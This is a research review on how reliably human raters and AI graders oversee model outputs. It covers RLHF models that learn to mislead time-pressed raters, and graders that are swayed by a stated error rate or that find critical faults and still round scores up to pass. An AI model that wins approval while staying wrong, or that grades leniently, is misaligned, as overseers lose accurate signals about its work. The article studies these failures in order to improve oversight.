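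Some contradictory ratings point to a cause. When a chatbot merely repeated a user's words, one person scored the reply 47 one time and 1 another, which suggests they had not read it the first time or had misunderstood the task. Another reply, a neutral one about whether Kanye West is a good role model, got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. But the researchers classified most of the 44 clearest contradictions in PRISM as non-attitudes, usually because they could think of no reason for anyone's opinion of a greeting to change. Those scores could also have come from people clicking through greetings without reading them.

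Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment that randomly gives raters more pay for careful work, a clearer definition of what to judge, or the option to say they have no opinion. If the extra pay made repeated scores match, low effort would be the likely cause. If the clearer definition helped more, the unclear question was probably the cause. If raters often chose "no opinion" and scored the remaining items consistently, many of the original scores were probably non-attitudes.

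### Training for approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model to win approval makes its wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning.

The researchers used three training signals. For the stories, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two AI answers. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

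They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions to judge the story answers in three minutes each, and 10 students experienced in Python to judge the programs in ten minutes each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Readers with no time limit had established the right answers for the stories, and a full set of tests determined whether each program worked.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | False acceptance, before and after training |
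|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair. In one case, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

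The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. On the stories, they used the full three minutes both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the errors had become harder to find or, in Lijo's terms, training had raised the time needed to find one. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests. The programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on tests.

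Raters had three minutes, but the stories average about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Even a diligent rater therefore had to judge mostly from the argument and whatever passages they could find in time.

The hurried raters in this experiment only judged the results, although people often describe it as training a model against them. The first reward model learned from people who had no time limit. The experiment therefore shows how a model can improve at winning approval without improving at the task, but it does not show that careless labels caused the change.

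### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, blame much of the result on flaws in the training setup. While rerunning the story experiment, they found that the software had cut each story to fit a prompt of about 480 tokens, and that the reward model was not given the story. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

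A model can seldom learn to answer correctly from so little information, but it can still learn to argue well. In the replication, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. With the general preference signal, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from providing the full story.

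The researchers repeated only one of the three training setups, and did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive in the 28% of cases it gets wrong, and only new raters could show whether it had. The researchers also found a milder version of the same flaw in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that experiment.

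The original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This defense fits the reward model, which resembles the analyst who approves a brief without opening a filing. It is less convincing for the model that writes the answers, since a developer would normally let that model read the document it has to discuss. The experiment is therefore best treated as an extreme case, in which the writing model usually lacks the information to answer and the reward model cannot check what it wrote. To test the effect of careless labels directly, researchers could give the writing model the whole story and vary the share of labels from raters who skipped it.

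### Filtering, weighting and noise-robust training

After collecting a preference dataset, developers can filter out suspect labels, give them less weight, or use a training method designed to tolerate some wrong labels. All three can reduce the effect of random labels, but they can also worsen the bias from a shortcut that evaluators share.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding unreliable raters by repeating 5–8% of each person's items. In their example, this adds $250 to a labeling budget of $5,000. The developer can then drop raters who often contradict themselves, or weight each rater's labels in training by the rater's consistency. Like any test with repeated items, this one misses raters who follow a shortcut consistently.

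Filtering raters by how often they agree with the majority is riskier. In the earlier example, 60% of raters take the shortcut of choosing the confident answer, which is wrong in 30% of pairs. With enough raters per pair, the majority always chooses the confident answer, so the raters who check disagree with the majority in 30% of pairs and those who take the shortcut never do. A developer who drops the raters with the most disagreements would remove everyone who checks.

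Dropping the pairs that divide raters causes a similar problem. In this example, raters disagree only when the confident answer is wrong, so the filter would remove all those pairs. The confident answer would be right in every remaining pair, and the reward model could not learn from them that confidence and correctness can differ. When raters disagree over taste, the filter would also discard legitimate preferences.

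Noise-robust training corrects for an assumed rate of mistakes. If the developer believes that a share $\epsilon$ of the labels are coin flips, and an answer wins a share $s$, the corrected share is

$$\frac{s-\epsilon/2}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.3$, this correction turns 78% back into 90%, fully reversing the damage in the coin-flip example. But if 60% of the labels favor a confident wrong answer, the same correction raises that answer's share to 64%. Other methods give less weight to labels to which the reward model assigns low probability. If the model has already learned that confident answers usually win, those labels would include the ones from raters who checked and found the confident answer wrong.

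More flexible methods estimate a separate reliability for each rater and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these methods could account for much of the inconsistency they found. But if 60% of raters favor one answer and 40% the other, we cannot tell from the labels alone which group checked the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train any reward models, so it is unclear whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce better ones.

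To detect a shortcut that raters share, such as favoring confident answers, a developer needs some labels from people who are known to have checked the answers. Experts could check a few hundred pairs without a time limit, and the developer could keep the pairs in which the more confident answer is wrong. If the reward model usually scores the confident answer higher on these pairs, it has learned the shortcut, and more labels from the original raters are unlikely to correct it.

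## Experiments that vary how hard an AI grader works

Researchers can't set how carefully a person checks, but they can come close with an AI grader by having the same model judge the same output with more or less computation. To use more computation, the grader can write more reasoning tokens before its verdict, open more sources, run more tests on a program, or judge the output many times and put the verdicts to a vote.

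An operator can partly control how hard an AI grader works by choosing an effort level or a number of votes. The prompt can also change effort, for instance by stating how serious a missed error would be or how often errors occur. Within those limits, the stopping point depends on the model, which may stop almost immediately. Citing Anthropic's documentation, Shen and colleagues report that Anthropic's models can skip reasoning at lower settings on problems they treat as simple. The same effort level can also lead to different amounts of work in different models.

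### A code reviewer at three effort settings

Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (from most to least expensive), review the same 90 code changes at low, medium and high effort. All the changes were to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Each model received the original request and a copy of the program, and could read files, run code and write its own tests, but had no internet access. The researchers told it to reject a change only if the change failed to meet a requirement or malfunctioned in a way that mattered. By the corrected labels, 55 of the changes were wrong and 35 were correct.

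| Model and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review | Cost per extra catch, compared with the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 | |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 | $0.41 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 | $2.30 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 | |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 | $0.12 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 | $0.30 |
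| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 | |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 | $0.02 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 | $0.05 |

High effort reduced false acceptance in all three models. Opus at high effort caught 13 wrong changes that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only one that it had caught at low effort. For Haiku, the counts were 16 and 1, and for Sonnet they were 12 and 3. The Sonnet result has a p-value of 0.018, which is above the significance threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers used because they were testing three hypotheses.

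The researchers preregistered only the Opus experiment. They wrote a plan for Sonnet and Haiku but never filed it, and after seeing the data they replaced its hypotheses with the ones from the Opus experiment. The results for the two smaller models are therefore exploratory.

Opus rejected two correct changes at every effort level, so its gain did not come from rejecting more of everything. Haiku, by contrast, caught eight more wrong changes at medium effort than at low, but it also rejected five more correct ones. Its judgment clearly improved only at high effort.

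Opus gained almost nothing from working above medium effort. The preregistered test ruled out the possibility that its rate of accepting wrong changes was more than 15 percentage points higher at medium effort than at high. Medium effort saved 20% of the cost, less than the 30% the researchers had hoped for. It saved 39% for Sonnet and 51% for Haiku, but for those models the data could not rule out a difference of more than 15 points.

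The cost of catching one more wrong change depends on what share of the changes are wrong. Moving Opus from medium to high effort added $2.30 to the total cost of 90 reviews and caught one more wrong change. In this sample, 61% of changes were wrong, but among Django changes that pass the benchmark's original tests, the stricter tests reject only 16.7%. At that lower rate, if reviews cost the same, each extra catch would cost about $8.40 for that move, about $1.50 for moving Opus from low to medium, and about 19 cents for moving Haiku from medium to high. All three costs are low for a team that loses an hour of a programmer's time to each faulty change. The $8.40 figure is very uncertain because it depends on a net difference of one change.

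None of these settings makes the reviewer reliable enough to decide which changes to accept. If 16.7% of incoming changes were wrong, 9.1% of the changes that Opus accepted at medium effort would still be wrong.

### What the extra effort did

All 28 reviews that used no reasoning tokens approved the change. Eighteen of them came from Opus at low effort, which skipped reasoning on 12 of the 35 correct changes and 6 of the 55 wrong ones. It skipped correct changes about three times as often as wrong ones, so the skipping was not random. Skipping explains little of Opus's false acceptance, because it accepted 37 wrong changes at low effort and used some reasoning on 31 of them. If it had rejected the other six, it would still have accepted 56% of the wrong changes, compared with 47% at medium effort.

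Running code may matter more than reasoning at length. When Opus went from low to medium effort, its median number of tool calls rose from three to four, its median number of test runs rose from one to two, and it caught 11 more wrong changes. From medium to high effort, it wrote more but made no more tool calls or test runs, and it caught one more wrong change. Sonnet's largest gain also came at the step where its tool calls doubled. But the researchers did not vary tool use separately, and a difficult change might lead to both more tool calls and a different verdict.

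Extra effort could help a reviewer find more defects, or make it more willing to reject a change for a defect it has found. Shen and colleagues had other Claude models read the reviews and record whether each one described the defect that the stricter tests had exposed. Reviewers had described that defect in 146 of the 205 reviews that rejected a wrong change, and in 111 of the 290 that approved one.

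Combining the two kinds of review helps separate finding a defect from deciding to reject the change. At low effort, Opus described the defect in 23 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected 12 of those 23. At high effort, it described the defect in 36 and rejected 22 of those. The number of changes in which the reviewer described the defect also rose from 25 to 34 for Sonnet and from 21 to 33 for Haiku. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from finding more defects. However, reviewers write less at low effort, so they may have noticed some defects without mentioning them, and no person checked how the reviews were coded.

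Remembering the official fix may also lead a reviewer to accept more wrong changes. The requests come from a public project, and Opus could often reproduce the official fix from the text of the request alone. Where it remembered the whole fix, it accepted 57% of wrong changes at high effort, compared with 31% where it remembered only part. It may have approved changes that resembled the fix it knew, but the requests with fully remembered fixes may also have been harder to review, so it is uncertain whether memory caused the difference. With more effort, Opus accepted fewer wrong changes in both groups.

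### Changes that may not be wrong

The largest doubt about these numbers is whether the changes labeled wrong were actually wrong. The stricter tests come from the official fix and sometimes check behavior that the request never mentioned. After the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 judged that the request did not require the tested behavior for 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, and it found a clear requirement for only six. If those judgments are right, a reviewer that accepted many of the 32 was following its instructions.

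Without the 32, the data no longer show for any model that high effort is more accurate than low, or that medium is nearly as accurate as high. But the estimates hardly change. Opus accepted 13 of the remaining 23 wrong changes at low effort and 8 at high, a fall of 22 percentage points, the same as in the full sample. Haiku's fall was 26 points instead of 27. The hypotheses lose support mainly because the sample is smaller. The benefit of effort may well be real, but the true rate of false acceptance could be much lower than the table suggests. Opus accepted only one of the six clearly wrong changes at medium and high effort, though six changes are too few to support an estimate.

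The experiment also covers only one project, one prompt and one family of models, and each model reviewed each change once per setting. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that puts every code upload through an AI review. Zhang is also part of the Trust My Bot project, while Wang declares no competing interest. Claude Opus 5.5 computed the statistics and drafted the paper, which the researchers then reviewed. Their data and analysis code are mostly public, and the findings do not favor sellers of AI reviews.

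### A grader that follows the prompt's arithmetic

Lijo's experiment varied the reasons for checking rather than the effort setting, which leaves the grader to decide what to check. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could verify all nine figures in a business brief with nine lookups. The prompt said that each lookup took 3 minutes and that an escaped error would waste 10 hours. Checking everything therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error.

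In one part of the experiment, the prompt stated the true error rate, and Lijo varied that rate over 120 reviews.

| Stated error rate | Expected loss without checking | Cost of a full check | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 minutes | 27 minutes | Looked up nothing in about three reviews out of four |
| 5% | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | Checked every line in 54% of reviews |
| 10% or more | 60 minutes or more | 27 minutes | Checked every line in every review |

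The reviewer checked either nothing or everything in 96% of these reviews. The average number of lookups rose smoothly with the error rate, which could wrongly suggest that the reviewer gradually became more careful within each review. At the 2% rate, the reviewer wrote out the comparison between the two costs in all 20 reviews with at most one lookup.

Lijo's mathematical model predicts a gradual increase in checking. Here a partial check would also have been slightly better in some cases. In a separate test with a fixed number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup would bring the expected total to

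$$3+0.05\times0.68\times600\approx 23\text{ minutes},$$

compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for none. The loss from ignoring this option is small, and the 32% comes from only 25 drafts.

The same arithmetic explains why the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews when the prompt falsely gave the error rate as 3% instead of 30%. At 3%, approving a draft unread loses an expected 18 minutes, which is less time than checking takes. Based on the times given in the prompt, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an average of 135 minutes per draft to the wrong figures that remained in 22.5% of the briefs.

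A warning to treat the claim as unverified hardly helped, and 17.5% of briefs still kept a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. This may be because the warning gave it no other number to use. Lijo cites two results by other researchers that suggest removing the claim would work better. AI graders that had seen an earlier score were still influenced by it when told to disregard it, whereas removing misleading descriptions from code changes restored an AI reviewer's ability to find faults. An operator who isn't sure of a system's error rate should probably leave it out of the prompt.

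Leaving information about the drafting model out of the prompt also has a drawback. Without it, the reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing, because all 20 were already right. Having one model draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, took 3.2 times as long, and was no more accurate.

Lijo worked alone, with help from Claude on the code and the text, and tested only one reviewer model. Lijo fixed the plan before the main run but did not file it with an outside registry, and planted the errors because the drafting model made none in 140 briefs. The most important limitation is that the prompt stated prices for a lookup and for a miss, which encourages a reviewer to compare them. A grader given no prices might check more evenly, or might not respond to a claimed error rate at all.

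### Longer reasoning

Other studies change only how much a grader reasons, and their results range from large gains to none. Gains are easiest to find in small models that otherwise answer immediately. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) had three small versions of Qwen3, an open model that can run with its reasoning on or off, choose the better of two answers. Reasoning made the judges more accurate. Showing a judge seven worked examples instead took 4.5 times as much computation and gave less than half the gain.

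The judges were also harder to mislead when reasoning was on. In a test of whether long-winded answers would sway them, their verdicts stayed consistent 83% of the time with reasoning and 74% without it. Hurried human raters are suspected of a similar bias towards longer answers.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared matched judges with and without reasoning, including somewhat larger Qwen3 models, on three benchmarks. When both judges give the same verdict, reasoning only adds cost. When they differ, picking the better judge for each item could raise accuracy, but the possible gain is smaller for larger models because they already judge well without reasoning.

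*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) measured how often AI graders' pass or fail verdicts matched a human expert's on 200 attempted proofs. The graders were given a correct proof to compare with each attempt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the expert 84% of the time at both its default setting and high reasoning, though high reasoning cost four times as much. With only 200 proofs, a true difference of a few points could easily go undetected. On the same task, more reasoning greatly increased how often GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap open model from OpenAI, matched the expert.

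The correct proof probably made grading easier, since a grader can compare the two arguments instead of working out what a valid one looks like. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which the grader must judge each step of a solution to a recent olympiad problem. Longer reasoning improved the verdicts of GPT-5 and two GPT-OSS models on this task.

Most of these results show diminishing returns. Going from no reasoning to some helps small judges a lot, while Opus on code and Gemini on proofs gained little from a reasoning setting above their usual one. The point where extra reasoning stops helping differs by model and task, so an operator has to find it by testing. A grader's price isn't a good guide to its accuracy. In Grayzel's comparison, GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning setting was about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 at a hundredth of the cost.

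### More votes

Another way to spend computation is to ask for many verdicts. If a grader notices a certain error in 30% of its attempts, 16 independent attempts will almost certainly notice it at least once. The difficulty lies with correct outputs. A grader that wrongly objects to a correct proof in 5% of attempts will do so at least once in 16 attempts with probability

$$1-0.95^{16}=56\%.$$

Rejecting proofs after a single objection would discard more than half of the good ones. Requiring more objections keeps more of the good proofs but also lets more bad ones through.

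Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured how much voting can help an AI grader. They considered an AI system that produces many attempted proofs, few of them valid, for a small number of experts to read. The grader should reject as many bad proofs as possible while rejecting no more than, say, 5% of the good ones. They used fairly weak graders, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini, to imitate the difficulty of problems at the edge of a model's ability.

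Extra votes soon stopped helping. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 41.4% of the bad proofs with 16 votes per proof and 39.7% with 64. On research-level problems, it rejected 35.6% with either number of votes. Pandit and colleagues also found that sampling several verdicts did not help, although longer reasoning did.

Voting reaches a limit because more votes only measure more precisely how often the grader objects to a proof. If it objects to a good proof more often than to a bad one, no number of votes will put them in the right order. In an extreme case from Nie and colleagues' data, at least two of the 100 good proofs used to choose a cut-off drew an objection in all 16 judgments. Repeated votes by one model don't follow Lijo's exponential detection curve because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

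Taking a vote across repeated reviews also doesn't help when the verdict never changes. Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its reviews at high effort, and all 20 verdicts stayed the same. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%.

Different models might correct each other better, but their majority vote can still be less accurate than the best of them alone. Grayzel combined three cheap graders, and their majority matched the human verdict on 85.5% of the 200 proofs, while the best single grader matched it on 87.5%. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, the majority vote accepted about 16% of the bad proofs and rejected 9% of the good ones. Requiring all three to approve lowered the share of bad proofs accepted to about 7% but raised the share of good proofs rejected to 22%. Overall accuracy was about the same under both rules, so an operator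 can use the voting rule to choose which kind of mistake to reduce, at no extra cost.

A cheap combination of this kind might work for the code reviews. Opus at medium effort caught 29 of the 55 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort caught 27, but only 22 of these were the same. A rule that rejected a change if either model did would have caught 34 for about 10 cents per review, while Opus alone at high effort caught 30 for 12 cents. The combined rule would also have rejected up to 6 of the 35 correct changes instead of 2. It would need a test on new changes.

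*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) finds that graders improve when they evaluate repeatedly, use finer scores and judge each criterion separately, and that this helps them pick the best of several attempts at a long task. Picking the best attempt is a different problem from rejecting bad ones. Two good attempts may both get 8 out of 10 at first, and averaging several finer scores can separate them. These methods can therefore help a grader choose between attempts even if repeated votes do little to expose an error that it consistently overlooks.

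### Splitting the search from the verdict

Nie and colleagues got much more from the same graders by changing what the computation was for. Their method, OSVerify, works as follows:

1. A model splits the proof into parts, and may split those parts once more.
2. For the whole proof and for each part, the model lists possible errors, with the complete proof still in view.
3. A second prompt takes one alleged error at a time and asks whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The model answers 16 times for each alleged error.
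4. The method rejects the proof if enough of those answers call any single error serious.

Searching widely produces many false alarms, and the separate check removes most of them. When the grader could reject at most 5% of good proofs, switching from voting to OSVerify raised the share of bad proofs that GPT-OSS-120B rejected from 38% to 70% on the Putnam problems, from 69% to 85% on Hard2Verify, and from 36% to 58% on the research problems. If an expert received 100 attempted Putnam proofs, 10 of them good, the expert would still have to read about 65 after voting and about 36 after OSVerify.

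When each method used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof, OSVerify rejected 86% of the bad proofs and voting rejected 41%, so OSVerify's advantage doesn't come just from using more computation. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best configuration for each budget on the same proofs used to measure these rates.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar advantage for narrow questions when it tested whether AI graders could tell that an AI-written clinical note had left something out. On a scale where higher scores mean better detection, a high reasoning budget raised the score of a grader with a plain prompt from 0.57 to 0.67. It did not improve the score when the researchers had carefully written the prompt for finding omissions. Even with high reasoning and a list of about 38 facts to look for, a grader that judged the note as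 a whole scored 0.70, while a process that asked about a similar list one fact at a time scored 0.79.

An omission leaves no suspicious sentence in the note, so a grader won't find it by rereading. A question about each fact forces the grader to make a comparison it might otherwise skip. In the business brief, a separate question about each of the nine figures would likewise keep the reviewer from deciding that the brief as a whole wasn't worth checking.

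Nie and colleagues tested their own method, and their sets of proofs were small. With 50 good Putnam proofs, a 5% limit allows only two wrongful rejections, so a few unusual proofs can change the result substantially. In the main comparison, they also chose the cut-offs using the same proofs they were scoring. In a more realistic trial, they chose the cut-offs using 100 other good proofs and then applied them to the Putnam set. Voting could not meet the 5% limit without accepting everything, so it rejected none of the 58 bad proofs. OSVerify rejected 45 of the bad proofs and 2 of the 50 good ones.

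## Tests of what AI graders miss

More computation helps an AI grader that has checked too little. It helps much less if the grader can't recognize a fault, or if it notices the fault and approves the output anyway. Tests with known answers can help distinguish these failures, especially when the grader lists its findings along with its verdict.

### Checking one requirement

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of 2,458 yes-or-no questions. For each one, a grader must decide whether a piece of AI work meets a single written requirement. The work is either a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens, or the full record of a coding agent's session, averaging 49,400. Two groups of people independently answered every question and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers rechecked the rest.

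In one example, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key from a file. The agent's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secrets or to mention this rule. The agent refuses but cites the rule, so it fails the requirement to keep the hidden instructions out of its reply. An AI grader marked the requirement as met because the agent had protected the key.

The benchmark's score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements that the grader accepts and the share of unmet ones that it rejects. Guessing scores 50. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the coding agents met 83% of their requirements, so a grader that always answered yes would be 83% accurate.

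Of 18 AI graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports (94.7) and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding (89.4). The two groups of people averaged 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding, but these scores are somewhat inflated because the answer key kept any mistake that both groups made. The worst grader was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which scored 51.6 on reports and 61.7 on coding. Its score on reports is close to guessing, which suggests a lack of ability, but it was also the only grader that ran without a reasoning mode.

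The best graders ran at high reasoning settings, so a low setting doesn't explain their mistakes. Difficulty doesn't explain most of them either, because the leading graders should all fail on questions that are too hard. The mistakes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding.

Different standards seem to explain much of this. On coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tended to accept partial answers, and Claude was stricter about facts and formatting. DeepSeek V4 Pro approved an English reply that was supposed to be in Chinese, on the grounds that the user had written in English.

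Other mistakes look more like incomplete checking. One report was supposed to use only information from 2019–2023. Gemini approved the report because it stated that time frame, but missed older evidence in the text.

Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which told graders to answer yes only if the work met the requirement explicitly and completely. On coding, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5. The prompt gave them no new evidence, so they could evidently recognize many faults that they had been approving. They most likely approved those faults because their standard was lenient, though the strict prompt may also have made them read more carefully. The same prompt lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger grader, by 9.2 points.

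### Checking several requirements at once

Having a grader check several requirements in one pass can save a lot of computation. Peng and colleagues tested this with six graders on a fifth of the questions. The table shows the change in score, in points, for three of the graders, compared with checking each requirement separately.

| Requirements per pass | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 |
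|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, two | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
| Coding, three | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 |
| Coding, four | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 |
| Coding, five | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 |
| Reports, four | −1.1 | −1.9 | −1.1 |

These graders scored between 81 and 84 on the full set of coding questions when they checked one requirement at a time. A loss of 30 points or more brings them close to guessing. They can judge each requirement on its own, so the loss doesn't come from misunderstanding the requirements.

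This is the closest benchmark evidence on what happens when a grader divides its effort, since only the number of requirements graded per pass changes. The small losses on reports fit this explanation, because a report is about a seventh as long as a coding session, and a session's evidence may be scattered across dozens of steps.

However, Peng and colleagues did not measure how much reasoning the graders gave each requirement, so the graders may not have worked less on each one. Keeping five questions in mind over a long record may also be harder in itself. Formatting errors are another possible explanation. In a batch, the grader must attach each verdict to the right identifier, and the researchers replaced unreadable answers with random ones, so a grader that checked everything carefully but garbled the format would look as if it had guessed. The researchers do not say how often they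 replaced answers.

The sample is also small. A fifth of the coding questions is about 169 questions, and perhaps 29 of those concern unmet requirements. The score averages four categories, and the smallest may contain only three unmet requirements, so one changed verdict there could move the total by four points. Kimi lost less accuracy with five requirements than with four, which is probably noise. But all six graders lost accuracy on coding with four or five requirements, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance.

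Majority votes recovered little by comparison. On coding, the largest gain was 4.5 points, and most of the improvement came within three to five votes. On reports, no grader gained more than 1.2 points. Extra votes make errors more likely on questions where a single judgment is usually wrong, as they do with human raters who share a shortcut. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding requirements, and voting removed its occasional right answers on those. Its score rose 0.6 points with three votes but was 3.6 points below its starting level with nine.

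### Finding a fault and forgiving it

A grader can also find a fault without lowering the score for it. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose that scientists publish a structured package of claims, code, results and failed attempts instead of a conventional paper. Their AI grader reads a package without running the code, lists the faults by severity, and scores six qualities from 1 to 5. They tested it by planting five faults in each of 23 packages.

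| Planted fault | Packages in which the grader found it |
|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the records list as a failure | 23 of 23 |
| A claim stretches a narrow result to cover everything | 23 of 23 |
| A main claim no longer states what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment supports a claim that doesn't exist | 5 of 23 |

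The grader always detected when a claim pointed to a missing experiment, so it could recognize a broken reference. It seldom detected when an experiment pointed to a missing claim, because it checks the package claim by claim and no claim leads to that experiment. These misses come more from how it searches than from a lack of ability. Searching harder in the same way probably wouldn't catch them, but a short program that compares the list of claims with the list of experiments would, and Liu and colleagues recommend one.

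In 22 of the 23 packages, the grader labeled the claim that recommended a failed approach as a critical fault. Under its rubric, the score for the relevant quality should be 1 if the claims contradict the records, and only 2 if the records are perfunctory. The grader gave 3 or 4 in all 22 cases. It also rounded its overall average up in 17 of the 23 packages, by just enough to pass the acceptance line.

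In those 22 cases, the grader had already found the fault and called it critical, so neither low effort nor low ability can explain the scores. It became lenient when it turned its findings into a number. The rubric did not allow a 3 for otherwise thorough records with a single contradiction, and arguing that such records deserve one doesn't excuse the rounding.

A lenient score on one quality can change the overall verdict. Suppose the other five qualities each get a 4, and the package needs an average of 3.8 to pass. If the sixth gets a 1, the average is 3.5 and the package fails, but a 3 raises the average to 3.83 and it passes. If a developer trained a model on only the scores, the model would get almost no signal about a fault that the grader had described in words.

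The test did not include unaltered packages, so the grader's rate of false alarms is unknown. Liu and colleagues also counted a fault as found if the grader flagged the right item, even if it flagged the item for a different problem. They designed both the package format and the grader.

When a grader gives only a mark, it is much harder to tell what went wrong. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three AI models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. All three failed the written part, in which candidates have two hours to draft a judgment. The researchers describe weaknesses including invented material, wrong citations of the law and poor argument. An AI grader also marked the drafts, and its marks often differed from those of the official examiners.

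A grader might miss a wrong citation because it did not look up the provision, or because it lacks the knowledge of Polish procurement law needed to recognize that the provision doesn't apply. It might also give credit for any conclusion that matches the reference answer, regardless of the reasoning. The marks alone don't show which of these happened. The study used models that are now old, including GPT-4o, and only three models took the exam, so it is weak evidence of how often current graders make such mistakes.

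### A standard that shifts with earlier work

A grader's standard can also change without instruction. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, studied graders that check one solution, repair it, and then check another in the same conversation. They used step-by-step math solutions that people had already marked as correct or wrong.

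In the main condition, the conversation began with a check and repair that the same model had completed on a different problem. In a control condition, it began with an unrelated exchange of the same length. The request to check the new solution was identical in both. The researchers tested three small open models with five wordings of that request. In all 15 combinations, the earlier check and repair lowered the rate of false alarms (correct solutions that the grader rejected) by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control.

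A fall in false alarms might mean that the grader has become better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, or only that it objects less often. To find out which, the researchers also had the models check wrong solutions. The table compares the main condition with the condition that had no earlier context, for one wording.

| Model | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
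| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% to 15.7% | 90.8% to 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% to 19.7% | 90.1% to 88.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% to 62.6% | 96.9% to 95.7% |

Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. If $H$ is the share of wrong solutions that the grader rejects, $F$ the share of correct ones that it rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

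$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the grader tells correct solutions from wrong ones. The threshold, $c$, rises as the grader becomes more reluctant to object. For Ministral, the rates in the table show that sensitivity barely changes, from 1.37 to 1.40, while the threshold rises from −1.18 to −1.02.

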